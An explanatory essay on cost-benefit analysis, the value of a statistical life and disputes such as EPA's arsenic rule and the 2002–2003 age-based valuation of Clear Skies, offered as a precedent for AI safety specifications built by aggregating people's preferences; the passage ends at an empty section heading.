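# Cost-benefit analysis, QALYs and the politics of quantification as precedents for formally aggregated AI rules

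## How governments came to settle value conflicts by calculation

Cost-benefit analysis helps people choose between policies by valuing the gains and losses from each in money and comparing the totals. Governments use it most for decisions that trade lives, health, money and fairness against one another, where people disagree about which should take priority. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds federal dams and levees, was already estimating the costs and benefits of river works in the 1920s. American presidents have required such estimates for major regulations since 1981, and Britain and the European Union later set up comparable procedures. Health services use a related method that measures benefits in years of life in full health. Some AI researchers now propose writing safety rules for AI systems in a similar way, by collecting many people's preferences and combining them with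 a formula.

### The arsenic rule and its six parts

Arsenic occurs in some American groundwater, and drinking it for years raises the risk of bladder and lung cancer. Water systems can remove it, but the cost climbs steeply as the limit gets tighter. In January 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the limit from 50 micrograms per litre to 10. The old limit dated from 1975, before scientists classed arsenic as a carcinogen, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water*. EPA had compared four possible limits, and the table gives its estimates from *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2001), in millions of 1999 dollars a year at a 3 percent discount rate.

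| Limit (µg/L) | Total cost | Total priced benefit | Extra cost over the next looser limit | Extra benefit over the next looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.8 | 66.2–75.3 | 66.8 | 66.2–75.3 |
| 10 | 180.4 | 139.6–197.7 | 113.6 | 73.4–122.4 |
| 5 | 414.8 | 191.1–355.6 | 234.4 | 51.5–157.9 |
| 3 | 697.8 | 213.8–490.9 | 283.0 | 22.7–135.4 |

The benefit figures are ranges because EPA was unsure how many cancers arsenic causes.

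Any formal calculation of this kind needs inputs from people, a common unit, weights, a sum, a decision rule and someone in charge. Here the inputs from people were wages. Employers pay more for dangerous work, and economists infer from the difference how much money workers want for a small added risk of death. So workers in other industries, not the water systems' customers, supplied the central judgement.

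EPA used the dollar as the common unit. It put the value of a statistical life (what people together would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided) at $6.1 million. It expected a limit of 10 to prevent 21 to 30 cancer deaths a year, worth $130 million to $182 million. The rest of the benefit in the table comes from preventing non-fatal cancers.

The weights are harder to spot. EPA counted a dollar of cost the same whether a rich or a poor household paid it. Its main estimate also gave each avoided death the same value, $6.1 million, however long the cancer took to develop. When its analysts assumed a delay of 20 years and discounted at 7 percent, that value fell to $1.61 million, and the total value of the deaths avoided at the chosen limit fell to between $34 million and $48 million.

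EPA then added up the costs and the monetary value of the benefits across the country. Under a rule Congress set in 1996, the EPA Administrator, the head of the agency, could choose a limit looser than the technically feasible level of 3 micrograms if the benefits of that level would not justify its costs. The decision was therefore the Administrator's, although the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, also reviewed the regulation, as GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, records.

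The calculation did not settle the choice of limit. At the midpoint of each benefit range, a limit of 20 yields a net gain of about $4 million a year and a limit of 10 a net loss of about $12 million, so an agency maximising only the priced total would have picked 20. EPA picked 10. It could not price several other possible harms, among them skin cancer, kidney cancer and heart disease, and it argued, as a Cato Institute article recounts, that avoiding these made up the shortfall. EPA concluded in its fact sheet that 10 "maximizes health risk reduction at a cost justified by the benefits". In *The Arithmetic of Arsenic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) worked through the science and found that reasonable assumptions gave anywhere from 0 to 112 lives saved and from nothing to $560 million in benefits. He saw no obviously right decision in that range. A new administration postponed the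 rule and convened three expert panels, and on October 31, 2001, EPA announced that the limit would stay at 10.

Cost-benefit analysis is distinct from cost-effectiveness analysis and regulatory impact assessment. In a cost-effectiveness analysis, the analyst puts a price only on the costs and reports them per unit of outcome. EPA also did this, reporting a cost of $3.2 million to $4.8 million for each case of bladder or lung cancer avoided at a limit of 10. The ratio helps an official find the cheapest way to achieve an outcome, but somebody has to set a price limit to decide whether the outcome is worth the money. A regulatory impact assessment is a document in which an agency sets out the expected effects of a proposed rule, usually with a cost-benefit analysis inside.

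People also use "cost-benefit analysis" for much looser exercises. Sinden's *Formality and Informality* (2014) describes a spectrum. At the informal end, an official lists the good and bad effects and weighs them by judgement. At the formal end, an analyst prices all the effects of a whole range of options and looks for the point where one more step costs more than it brings in. The last two columns of the table attempt the formal kind. Tightening the limit from 10 to 5 would have cost another $234 million for at most $158 million in extra benefits, so that step fails on the effects EPA priced, even on the most favourable estimate. The step from 20 to 10 might pass or fail.

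### From river works to executive orders

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers was already estimating costs and benefits when Congress made a cost-benefit test law in 1936. Flood control acts in 1917 and 1928 had increased the Corps's budget and, with it, the pressure for accountability, according to the National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004). In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study every major river basin for navigation, hydropower, irrigation and flood control, and over the next decade its engineers produced many "308 reports" that included some estimate of costs and benefits. Gilbert White, who worked on floodplain policy, recalled in an oral history, the Corps's *Gilbert F. White*, that most of the first rudimentary efforts at such estimates were in those reports and that others came from the Bureau of Reclamation, the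 federal irrigation agency.

*The Origins and Development of Federal Flood Control Policy* (Jenkins and Gray, 2025) traces how flood control grew from an ad hoc federal activity in the 1850s into a clear federal responsibility in the 1930s. The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed federal participation in a project if its benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the estimated costs, wording that remains in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*. A project could therefore pass even if farmers behind a new levee gained while taxpayers a thousand miles away paid. Three years later the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks gave the idea a theoretical form, the Kaldor-Hicks test, under which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do so.

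Economists took over the method after the engineers had been using it for a generation. The Bureau of the Budget, OMB's predecessor, issued instructions on it in 1952, an interagency committee produced a manual that officials called the Green Book, and President Kennedy approved new standards in 1962. In the same years, academic economists such as Otto Eckstein and John Krutilla rebuilt the method on welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges policies by their effect on people's well-being. The benefit of a dam came to mean the most people would be willing to pay for what it provides, whether or not they actually paid.

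Military planners were working on a similar problem. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with Air Force funding, spent the 1950s comparing weapons by what each would achieve for a given budget. This was cost-effectiveness analysis rather than cost-benefit analysis, because the analysts did not try to put a dollar value on deterrence. Robert McNamara brought the approach into the Pentagon when he became defence secretary in 1961, and in 1965 President Johnson told civilian agencies to adopt the budgeting system that went with it.

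Regulation came next. President Carter first had OMB oversee analyses of what major rules would cost to comply with, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026). President Reagan went much further in February 1981 with Executive Order 12291. Agencies had to prepare an impact analysis for any rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more and, where the law allowed, could act only if the potential benefits to society would "outweigh" the potential costs. According to a 1981 comment hosted by the Cato Institute, earlier presidents had set no new substantive standard, while Reagan wanted a test that agencies would both apply and meet. The commentator also noted that the order did not explain how to pass the test when many of the benefits are unquantified.

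President Clinton replaced it in 1993. Under the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), an agency must make "a reasoned determination" that benefits "justify" costs. It must count qualitative effects as well as measurable ones, and should maximise net benefits, including "distributive impacts" and "equity". The Center for Progressive Reform, a group critical of cost-benefit analysis, reads the change from "outweigh" to "justify" as a small step towards a less formal kind of analysis. Clinton kept central review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) within OMB. President Obama reaffirmed the requirement that benefits justify costs in an order in the Federal Register (2011), and it remains in the White House's *EO12866 amended by EO14215*, the version in force since President Trump's amendments of 2025.

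In the 1980s Britain assessed what regulations cost businesses, and in 1998 it moved to full regulatory impact assessments. The European Commission launched its own system in 2002, which combined economic, social and environmental effects in a single assessment. Neither adopted a test as strict as Reagan's. Ministers and commissioners receive the assessment and then make a political decision.

### Porter's explanation, and the Corps as a test of it

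In the best-known account of this history, *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that strict numerical rules appeal to officials because their position is weak, not because they admire calculation. An official without a mandate from voters needs some other defence for an unpopular choice, and a decision by the numbers has, Porter writes, "at least the appearance of being fair and impersonal". People who are not trusted to use their own judgement must offer a procedure that outsiders can check.

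If he is right, an agency's methods should be loose while others trust it and become stricter when it comes under attack. The Corps fits this well. In Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the Corps's figures early in the century were usually accepted on its authority alone, and it had little need for standard methods. Around 1940 railways and utility companies began to contest the figures. The Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Reclamation then did the same, and when the agencies failed to negotiate a common method they turned to economic theory for one. In 2020 Porter added that the engineers had adopted the method reluctantly. They had their own ideas about where to build dams and had always depended on political bargaining. When challenged, they claimed that it was all a matter of calculation, and opponents in hearings and lawsuits then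 held them to that claim.

His comparisons support the same conclusion. *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recounts how Victorian accountants and actuaries, whose standing was high, fended off standardised methods and persuaded the government to rely on their discretion. French state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but as members of a secure elite they felt much less need to bind themselves to public formulas.

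The Corps fits this explanation less well. It was hardly weak in 1936, when it had a growing budget and friends in Congress. The legislators who wrote the test were also restraining themselves at least as much as the engineers, and the National Research Council quotes an observer who saw the act as an effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits". Distrust still played a part, but it was between branches of government and between rival agencies, and hardly involved the public. Reagan's order fits this pattern too, since a president who distrusted the regulators imposed cost-benefit analysis on them.

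It is also doubtful that the numbers earned any trust. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation each produced analyses that suited their own mandates and clients. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a campaign group, accuses the Corps of a history of distorting its analyses to justify projects. A press article reprinted in Coastal News Today's *9 times the US Army Corps of Engineers miscalculated badly* reports that Congress's auditors found the Corps's work in 2006 "fraught with errors, mistakes, and miscalculations". A Cato Institute article finds that cost-benefit analysis added to the deadlock, rather than relieving it, in Washington state's Chehalis Basin, where people have fought over flood control for more than a century. This evidence comes from critics, and the Chehalis Basin is a single case. Still, Porter's thesis explains why agencies adopt strict rules and does not imply that the rules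 end disputes. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (Porter, 2007) describes the method as an answer to the constrained political situations that created demand for it.

### Advisory and binding calculations

A calculation is binding when the official must follow its result, and advisory when she only has to consider it. The National Research Council treats the 1936 test as binding on the Corps, which must use it as a strict decision rule when recommending projects to Congress. Reagan's order came close to being binding wherever statutes left room. Clinton's is advisory in form. Under much of the Clean Air Act, the calculation has no legal role in setting limits, because Congress told EPA to set them without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health.

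Most economists who have spoken on the question think cost-benefit analysis should inform decisions without determining them. In 1996 Kenneth Arrow and ten other prominent economists recommended a cost-benefit analysis for every major regulatory decision, but they did not want agency heads "bound by a strict benefit-cost test". The National Research Council gives three reasons against a strict test: it does not account for who gains and who loses, the estimates may be very uncertain, and some effects have no sensible price.

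A legally binding test does not always decide what happens in practice, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* (2016) gives an example. In fiscal year 2016, Corps planners discounted future benefits at 3.125 percent, and a project whose benefits exceeded its costs at that rate could go to Congress for approval. For its budget request, the White House discounted the same project at 7 percent and largely left out anything with benefits below 2.5 times its costs. A dam could therefore pass the statutory test and win approval from Congress but get no request for construction money, because it fell below a threshold that the executive branch had set for itself.

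A January 2026 dispute shows the same gap between a figure's legal force and its influence on officials. In a rule on gas turbines, EPA announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, saying the old figures suggested more certainty than the science supported. The Mondaq commentary plays down the change, since those figures never legally determined the limits. Janet McCabe, who helped write such rules as an EPA official, argues in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (2026) that an effect without a price "doesn't exist" in cost-benefit analysis. The commentary has the stronger argument about what a court can enforce, but the Corps's budget history supports McCabe on how officials behave, since it shows that an advisory figure can decide which projects go ahead.

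### Three recurring charges

Critics have made the same three complaints about these calculations in nearly every field. One is technocracy, meaning that specialists make choices that belong to the public and argue in a language few others can follow. Rose-Ackerman (2011) records the split over OIRA's reviews, which some people defend as sound social science and others regard as a front for business interests. Porter's history partly answers the charge of technocracy, because explicit numbers gave outsiders something to attack, but the outsiders who attacked the Corps were railways and utilities that could pay for their own experts.

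Critics of hidden weighting complain that totals contain judgements of relative importance that nobody has stated. Sunstein describes cost-benefit analysis as a series of "acts of conversion" from lives, illness and environmental damage into money, and each conversion can contain such a judgement. EPA published how its arsenic figures changed under other assumptions about delay, so a patient reader could find the weight it gave to delay. It did not test its equal treatment of every household's dollar in the same way. Defenders can fairly reply that an official who decides by instinct also uses weights, which nobody can look up.

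Critics call cost-benefit analysis distributionally blind because a total does not show who pays and who gains. The Flood Control Act of 1936 made this a principle by counting benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue." The Center for Progressive Reform asks whether agencies should use rich or poor people's willingness to pay, since the rich can offer more for the same reduction in risk. In the arsenic case, EPA considered affordability separately from the total. It judged that a household with the median income could spend up to 2.5 percent of that income on water, and it acknowledged that half of all households earn less than the median.

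### A formally aggregated AI rule

The AI proposals contain the same six parts. They would produce a safety specification, a formal statement of which outcomes or behaviours of an AI system are acceptable. Its designers would collect preferences or scores from people with a stake in the system, put them on a common scale, and decide how much each person and each kind of harm counts. They would then apply an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences or scores into one ranking, score or decision. The result could be a ceiling on the probability of some harm, with a named body responsible for revising it. Proponents of the "guaranteed safe AI" framework want a mathematical proof, or something close to it, that a system stays within its specification. Under that framework, a verification program would check the system against the ceiling. The total favoured 20, but the EPA Administrator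 could point to effects it left out and choose 10. A verification program could not make such an exception, so people would have to use any discretion earlier, when they choose the inputs, weights and ceiling.

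## Putting a money value on small risks of death

EPA valued each cancer death that the arsenic rule would prevent at $6.1 million. Avoided deaths are the largest priced benefit of many EPA rules. They made up 85 percent of the priced benefits of the Clean Air Act, according to *Value of Statistical Life*, a study that pools earlier estimates. Raising the value assigned to each death can therefore turn a rule that fails a cost-benefit test into one that passes.

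### What the figure measures

Suppose an air pollutant gives each of a city's 100,000 residents a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from it each year. A filter would remove the risk, and each resident would pay up to $100 a year for it. Together they would pay $10 million, and the filter would prevent one death a year on average. The value of a statistical life (VSL) in this city is therefore $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the cut in her own risk gives the same answer:

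VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10,000,000

The death is "statistical" because it is an average over many possible outcomes. If the residents' risks are independent, then in a given year without the filter there is a 37 percent chance that nobody would die and a 26 percent chance that two or more people would.

No resident has agreed to die for $10 million, and few could pay that much to avoid certain death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) uses a similar example to show why the figure applies only to small changes in risk. Someone who would pay $1,000 to cut her risk by 1 in 10,000 would presumably pay about $2,000 for twice the cut, but her payments would stop rising in proportion once they took a large share of her income. The figure also does not measure anyone's worth to her family or her employer. British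 officials call it the "value of a prevented fatality", and HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising policies, warns that it "is not the value of a life" and is not meant for emergencies or rescues. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, admits that the usual term, "value of a statistical life", has often misled both the public and decision-makers, but keeps it because researchers and OMB use it.

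### Schelling's argument and Broome's objection

Economists used to value preventing a death by the future earnings it saved, so preventing a pensioner's death was worth almost nothing. In "The Life You Save May Be Your Own" (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money to save a named, sick child, yet hardly react to news that a lack of tax revenue will let hospitals decline and cause a few more deaths. He set aside the value of the named child's life and asked what people would pay to reduce a small risk to themselves. A safety programme gives each person only a slightly better chance of survival, so Schelling treated that better chance as something people could buy. He thought the people who would benefit were the natural ones to ask what it was worth, though he recognised that people find tiny probabilities hard to think about.

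The philosopher John Broome, then working as an economist, objected to valuing small risks of death this way in "Trying to Value a Life" (1978), because someone does die. His argument runs roughly as follows. A new road will kill one of a city's 100,000 residents, and nobody knows which. Each resident would accept $100 for bearing a 1 in 100,000 risk, so $10 million would compensate everyone. If the road brings gains of $12 million, it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test with $2 million to spare. Now suppose the planners learn the victim's name. No sum would compensate her, so the road fails the test, although its gains and the number of deaths are unchanged. Broome thought it absurd for a government to approve a project only because it does not know whom the project will kill, when it knows the project will kill someone.

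Several economists replied to Broome in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 1979, among them Michael Jones-Lee, and James Buchanan with Roger Faith. They defended valuing the risk before anyone knows the outcome. A government has to choose with the information it has at the time, and people accept small risks for modest gains whenever they drive to a cheaper shop. If every resident would accept the risk for $100, each of them judges the bargain a good one, including the one who will die. Broome's position is also hard to apply, because if no finite sum can offset a death, no project that will kill somebody can pass a cost-benefit test. Leaving a dangerous old road in place kills people too, so an official comparing it with a new project would face an unlimited loss on both sides. Broome concluded that governments needed a method other than compensation for valuing lives, not that they should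 treat lives as infinitely valuable. He worked on such a method for years, notably in *Weighing Lives* (2004).

The dispute is about whether to judge a policy by people's prospects beforehand or by what happens to them afterwards. The economists' reply works best when everyone bears a similar risk and shares in the gains, as motorists do on a public road. It is weaker for families beside a chemical plant, who bear most of the risk and may get little from the plant. The reply also depends on people receiving the $100 that makes the risk acceptable to them. The Kaldor-Hicks test does not require anyone to pay it, so the residents may bear the risk without compensation. Governments nevertheless adopted Schelling's approach.

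### Inferring the figure from wages

Most estimates come from the extra pay that dangerous jobs carry. To isolate that premium, an economist takes data on thousands of workers and fits an equation such as:

ln(wᵢ) = α + βpᵢ + γqᵢ + δXᵢ + εᵢ

Here wᵢ is worker i's hourly wage and ln is the natural logarithm. pᵢ is the number of deaths a year per 100,000 workers in her industry or occupation, and qᵢ is the rate of non-fatal injuries. Xᵢ stands for the other observed factors that affect pay, such as education, experience and union membership. α sets the starting level, γ and δ measure the effects of injuries and of the other factors, and εᵢ is the unexplained part. The economist wants to estimate β, roughly the proportional rise in pay that goes with one more death per 100,000 workers. If β is 0.002 and the average worker earns $50,000 a year, that extra risk goes with $100 more pay. A group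 of 100,000 workers would then receive $10 million for one more expected death.

The first difficulty is measuring p. Economists usually give each worker the average death rate of her industry or occupation, although an office clerk at a mining company faces less danger than a miner. Random errors in p push β towards zero. In its guidelines for economic analyses, EPA (2024) concedes that the wage studies behind its figure "may be subject to considerable measurement error".

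Dangerous jobs also differ from safe ones in ways that the data often miss. They may be dirtier or noisier, or belong to industries that pay well for other reasons. In "Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited" (1998), Peter Dorman and Paul Hagstrom controlled for industry characteristics and found little sign of a risk premium for non-union workers. If that is right, some published estimates reflect pay differences between industries rather than compensation for risk. People who mind danger least are also the most likely to take dangerous jobs, so the premium they accept may be too small for others. Children and retired people do not appear in the data.

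The method also requires workers to know the danger. The VSL comes out too low if they underestimate it, because they ask for too little extra pay, and too high if they exaggerate it. In a study published in 1984, Charles O'Connor and Kip Viscusi, the economist who has done most to develop wage-based estimates, showed chemical workers a warning label for a hazardous substance and told them that it would replace the chemicals they handled. The workers raised their estimates of the danger and wanted more pay. Defenders of the method can point to this sensible response. But a wage negotiated without such information would not have reflected the danger, and few workers learn the yearly death rate for their occupation.

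Publication bias pushes up the average wage-based estimate across published studies. Researchers and journals tend to drop results in which dangerous jobs pay no more than safe ones, and small studies have such wide margins of error that only large estimates look statistically significant. Analysts correct for this by checking whether less precise studies report higher values, then estimating what a very precise study would have found. Hristos Doucouliagos, T. D. Stanley and Margaret Giles did so in 2012 and concluded that the correction cuts the average by 70 to 80 percent. Kniesner and Viscusi's *A Tale of the Tails* (2024) uses a corrected average of $12.0 million from studies that draw on the newer national census of workplace deaths. The uncorrected average for these studies is only somewhat higher.

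Other ways of pooling the studies give different values. Janusz Mrozek and Laura Taylor, in *What Determines the Value of Life?* (2002), combined 33 wage studies and found that good practice supported only $1.5 million to $2.5 million in 1998 dollars, or about $2.7 million to $4.5 million in 2022 dollars. That is well under half of Kniesner and Viscusi's average. *Value of Statistical Life* combines seven such pooled analyses and estimates $8.0 million, with a 90 percent interval from $2.4 million to $14.0 million. So even with decades of data, an analyst could defend figures that differ by a factor of five.

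### Asking people directly

Surveys can include retired people, and they can cover cancer or pollution instead of accidents at work. A typical question is how much the respondent would pay for a product that cuts her yearly risk of death by a stated amount. She does not actually pay, so her answer may not match what she would do in a shop. Many respondents also largely ignore the size of the risk. Someone who offers $100 for a cut of 1 in 100,000 should offer nearly $200 for a cut of 2 in 100,000. If she offers $100 for both, her implied VSL is $10 million on the first question and $5 million on the second. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed such surveys in 1999 and found that most had this problem.

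British officials nonetheless rely on a survey. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2020), in *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*, traced the main British figure to a very small sample of the public in the 1990s. The researchers who ran the survey tried to avoid questions about tiny probabilities by asking two easier ones. In simplified form, they asked how much a person would pay to avoid an injury she was otherwise sure to suffer, then what risk of death she would accept from a treatment that prevented it. If she would pay £2,000 and accept a risk of 1 in 500, the implied value is £1 million. Uncertainty in either answer carries through to the result, and Chilton and colleagues acknowledge the concern that this chaining produces more extreme values. In the wider literature, they found estimates for a year of life ranging from £216 to £230,113.

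HM Treasury tells officials to use surveys only when they have no robust data on behaviour, because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. Chilton and colleagues found no suitable British data on behaviour for valuing a year of life, and recommended a new, larger survey.

### The figures governments use

EPA built its figure in the 1990s from 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991. Of these, 21 came from wage studies and five from surveys (EPA 2017). They range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. Three come from Kniesner and Leeth, for the United States, Australia and Japan. EPA's analysts fitted the 26 values to a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve that cannot go below zero and can have a long upper tail, and took its mean, which was $4.8 million in 1990 dollars.

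EPA has since kept using the same studies but updated the dollar value. The $6.1 million in the arsenic rule is the original figure adjusted for inflation to 1999. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives $7.4 million in 2006 dollars and recommends using that value regardless of the age or income of the people affected. For 2013, EPA (2016) also adjusted for income growth since 1990 and reached $9.7 million. The 2024 guidelines adjust only for inflation and give $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. The standard deviation around that mean is $7.2 million, and EPA acknowledges in the guidelines that the studies may reflect "obsolete preferences for risk and income".

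Between 2004 and 2008, EPA's air office valued preventing a death at $5.5 million in 2000 dollars, departing from the figure used by the rest of the agency. It based the new figure on two newer reviews of wage studies and did not send it through the agency's scientific peer review. MSNBC's *How to value life?* (2008) reported that the water office never adopted the change, so the value EPA put on preventing a death depended on whether the pollutant was in the air or the water.

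The table shows the latest figures. The American transport figure comes from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updated in March 2026. The British figure comes from *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. For general appraisals, HM Treasury tells officials to use the figure in the Department for Transport's data book.

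| Body | Value per death prevented | Prices of | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 | 26 estimates published 1974–1991, mostly from wages |
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 | Newer American wage studies |
| HSE | £2.264 million | 2025 | British survey of the 1990s, plus £570,000 in financial costs |

The department's figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has since risen with prices and real incomes. The British figure is roughly a fifth of the American one, a much larger gap than the difference in incomes would suggest. Much of the gap probably comes from using wage data in one country and surveys in the other. An academic study reported in The London Economic held that the British method, which then gave about £1.8 million, was invalid and that the value should be £8.59 million.

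### Why everyone gets the same figure

Richer people will pay more to avoid the same risk. Economists measure this with an income elasticity, the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when income rises by 1 percent. EPA has used values of 0.08, 0.4 and 1.0. At 0.4, if a household on $80,000 a year would pay $100 per person to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, one on $40,000 would pay about $76 and one on $160,000 about $132. The implied values of a statistical life, from the poorest household to the richest, are $7.6 million, $10 million and $13.2 million, but EPA applies a single value, here $10 million, to all three.

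Sunstein attacked this uniformity in "Valuing Life: A Plea for Disaggregation" (2004). He argued that if the reason for using willingness to pay is that it respects people's own judgements and serves their welfare, the agency should use the amounts people would actually pay. He wanted the figure to vary with the kind of risk, since people may pay more to avoid a death from cancer than a sudden one, and in principle with the person. The argument is clearest when the people protected also pay the cost. A water filter that costs $90 per person passes at the uniform value of $100, so the household on $40,000 must pay $90 for something it values at $76. The government has forced the household to buy something it would have refused, in order to treat it equally.

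When a factory's owners, rather than its neighbours, pay to clean up its emissions, poorer households gain from a high uniform figure, because more rules that protect them will pass. An agency that used a lower figure for poorer households would find more reasons to clean up rich neighbourhoods than poor ones. Sunstein accepted that poor people can benefit from a uniform value in such cases, though he thought cash would often help them more. His critics can answer that a safety regulator has no cash to hand out, so a lower figure would leave poor people with less protection.

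EPA also has practical reasons for uniformity. Its outside scientific advisers found that the research supported adjustments only for the timing of a risk and for growth in income over time, not for differences in income between people. Evidence on different kinds of risk is thin, and researchers disagree on how much factors such as control or voluntariness change the value. The guidelines also mention a moral worry that adjusting for a population's characteristics would imply support for protecting some groups less than others. Kniesner and Viscusi defend the average as fair, and add that it reflects what society would pay when a rule's effects spread broadly. The average gives the right total when everyone gets the same cut in risk, because the sum of people's payments then equals the average payment times the number of people, but it fails when a rule mainly protects the rich or the poor.

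For a 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, economists varied the value of a statistical life by income. They valued deaths in rich countries at about $1.5 million and deaths in the poorest at a tenth of that or less. Developing countries and campaigners protested, and governments approved a summary stating that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

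The uniform figure still contains a judgement about income. In the example above, the agency counts the poorer household's $76 as $100 when it adds up benefits, which gives each dollar that household would pay for safety an implicit weight of about 1.3. It also counts the richer household's $132 as $100, a weight of about 0.76. Costs carry no such weight, as in the arsenic rule, so a poor household's money counts for more when it would buy safety than when it pays a water bill. Economists who favour explicit income weights would apply them to both benefits and costs.

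EPA analysts may raise the value of future deaths avoided to reflect expected income growth, but they do not use a higher value for rich people than for poor people today. If average income doubled over forty years, an income elasticity of 0.4 would raise the figure by 32 percent, so someone living then could count for more because she would be richer. One can defend the first rule as a forecast of what people will want and the second as a commitment to equality, but the data on willingness to pay do not require an agency to combine them.

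A recent American dispute over how to value children's lives made the value judgement explicit. In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, issued guidance that set the value per statistical life for people under 18 at $26 million in sensitivity analyses, twice the adult figure. Commissioner Richard Trumka presented this as a matter of principle in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value We Place on Saving Children's Lives* and told industry opponents that "your values are not my values". The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. Its *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* argues that the doubling rested on four surveys, that a person's value would halve on her eighteenth birthday, and that the change looked like a way to inflate benefits. The commission added that it could still give children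 priority when choosing what to regulate. Its objections to the evidence are sound, since half of the surveys came from outside the United States and none concerned product safety. But they do not establish that a child and an adult should count equally, and the commission returned to a single figure partly for consistency with other agencies. EPA had already run into trouble over age in 2003, when it gave older people a lower value.

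## The lower value for people over 70: the EPA dispute of 2002–2003

In February 2002 President George W. Bush proposed the Clear Skies initiative, which would have cut power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury by about 70 percent through national caps and tradable permits. Its main benefit would have been fewer deaths from fine particles. In EPA figures that Kniesner and Viscusi reproduce, the plan would avoid 7,900 adult deaths in 2010, 6,000 of them among people aged 65 or over. The size of the estimated benefit therefore depended largely on the value EPA gave to preventing an older person's death.

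EPA's *Technical Addendum* (September 2002) contains two valuations of the plan. For the base estimate, the analysts followed the agency's usual method and valued each avoided death at $6.12 million, regardless of age. For the alternative estimate, they started from $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for people over 70, and counted fewer avoided deaths. The base estimate for 2020 was $96 billion and the alternative was $14.2 billion. When the proposal returned to Congress in 2003, the totals were $93 billion and $11 billion.

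Both estimates exceeded the plan's expected cost of $6.5 billion in 2020, so Clear Skies passed a cost-benefit test with either one. The lower values mattered more for anyone who wanted tighter caps, because they would have made the extra benefits look about a seventh as large.

### Where the gap came from

The lower figure for people over 70 drew nearly all the protest, but three other changes also shrank the estimate.

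EPA took its base estimate of deaths from cohort studies, which follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates in dirtier and cleaner cities. For the alternative estimate it used time-series studies, which compare daily deaths in one place as pollution rises and falls. Smoking and poverty barely change from one day to the next, so they don't distort these comparisons, but the comparisons miss damage that builds up over years. The analysts assumed for the alternative estimate that no such damage occurs, although EPA's Science Advisory Board had repeatedly recommended long-term studies. Even after they roughly doubled the one-day effect to allow for deaths on the following days, the alternative estimate was 7,200 deaths in 2020, compared with 11,900 in the base estimate.

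The starting value for younger people also fell, from $6.12 million to $3.7 million. In its critique *Cheapening the Value Of Life*, the environmental group NRDC says the administration got the lower value by leaving out the wage studies that supplied most of EPA's usual estimates.

EPA then counted years of life instead of deaths. An analyst who does this converts the VSL into a value per life year, the yearly amount that adds up to the VSL over a person's remaining life:

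value per life year = r × VSL ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

Here r is the discount rate and L is the number of years the person can expect to live. At 3 percent, $3.7 million spread over 35 years gives $172,000 a year, and $2.33 million (63 percent of $3.7 million) spread over 10 years gives $273,000. John Graham, the head of OIRA, cited the same two amounts in 2003 as evidence that the government considered older people's years "precious". The match suggests that the analysts valued an older person's year more highly only because they had divided a smaller sum among far fewer years.

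The last step was to multiply the value of a year of life by the number of years each person would have lost. In the 2020 figures, the average is $1.3 million per death, or about five years at $273,000 each. NRDC complained that many deaths counted for less than half a million dollars.

The table splits the fall in the value of avoided deaths in 2020 into these steps. It treats everyone over 65 as over 70, which slightly overstates the effect of the 37 percent cut.

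| Change | Multiplies the total by | Value of avoided deaths, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Base estimate | | 88.9 |
| 7,200 deaths instead of 11,900 | 0.61 | 53.8 |
| $3.7 million instead of $6.12 million | 0.60 | 32.5 |
| 37 percent less for older people | 0.72 | 23.4 |
| Everything else, mainly counting years lost | 0.40 | 9.4 |

The explicit reduction for age had the smallest effect. Removing it would have raised the finished alternative estimate from $9.4 billion to at most $14.9 billion, even if everyone saved had been over 70. Counting years of life lowered the estimate the most, and it also works against older people because they have fewer years left to lose.

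Another oddity of the method was that raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent lowered the base estimate but raised the alternative one, from $9.4 billion to $10.9 billion. At a higher rate, the same VSL implies a larger amount for each of the next few years, the only years the analysts counted.

### The British survey

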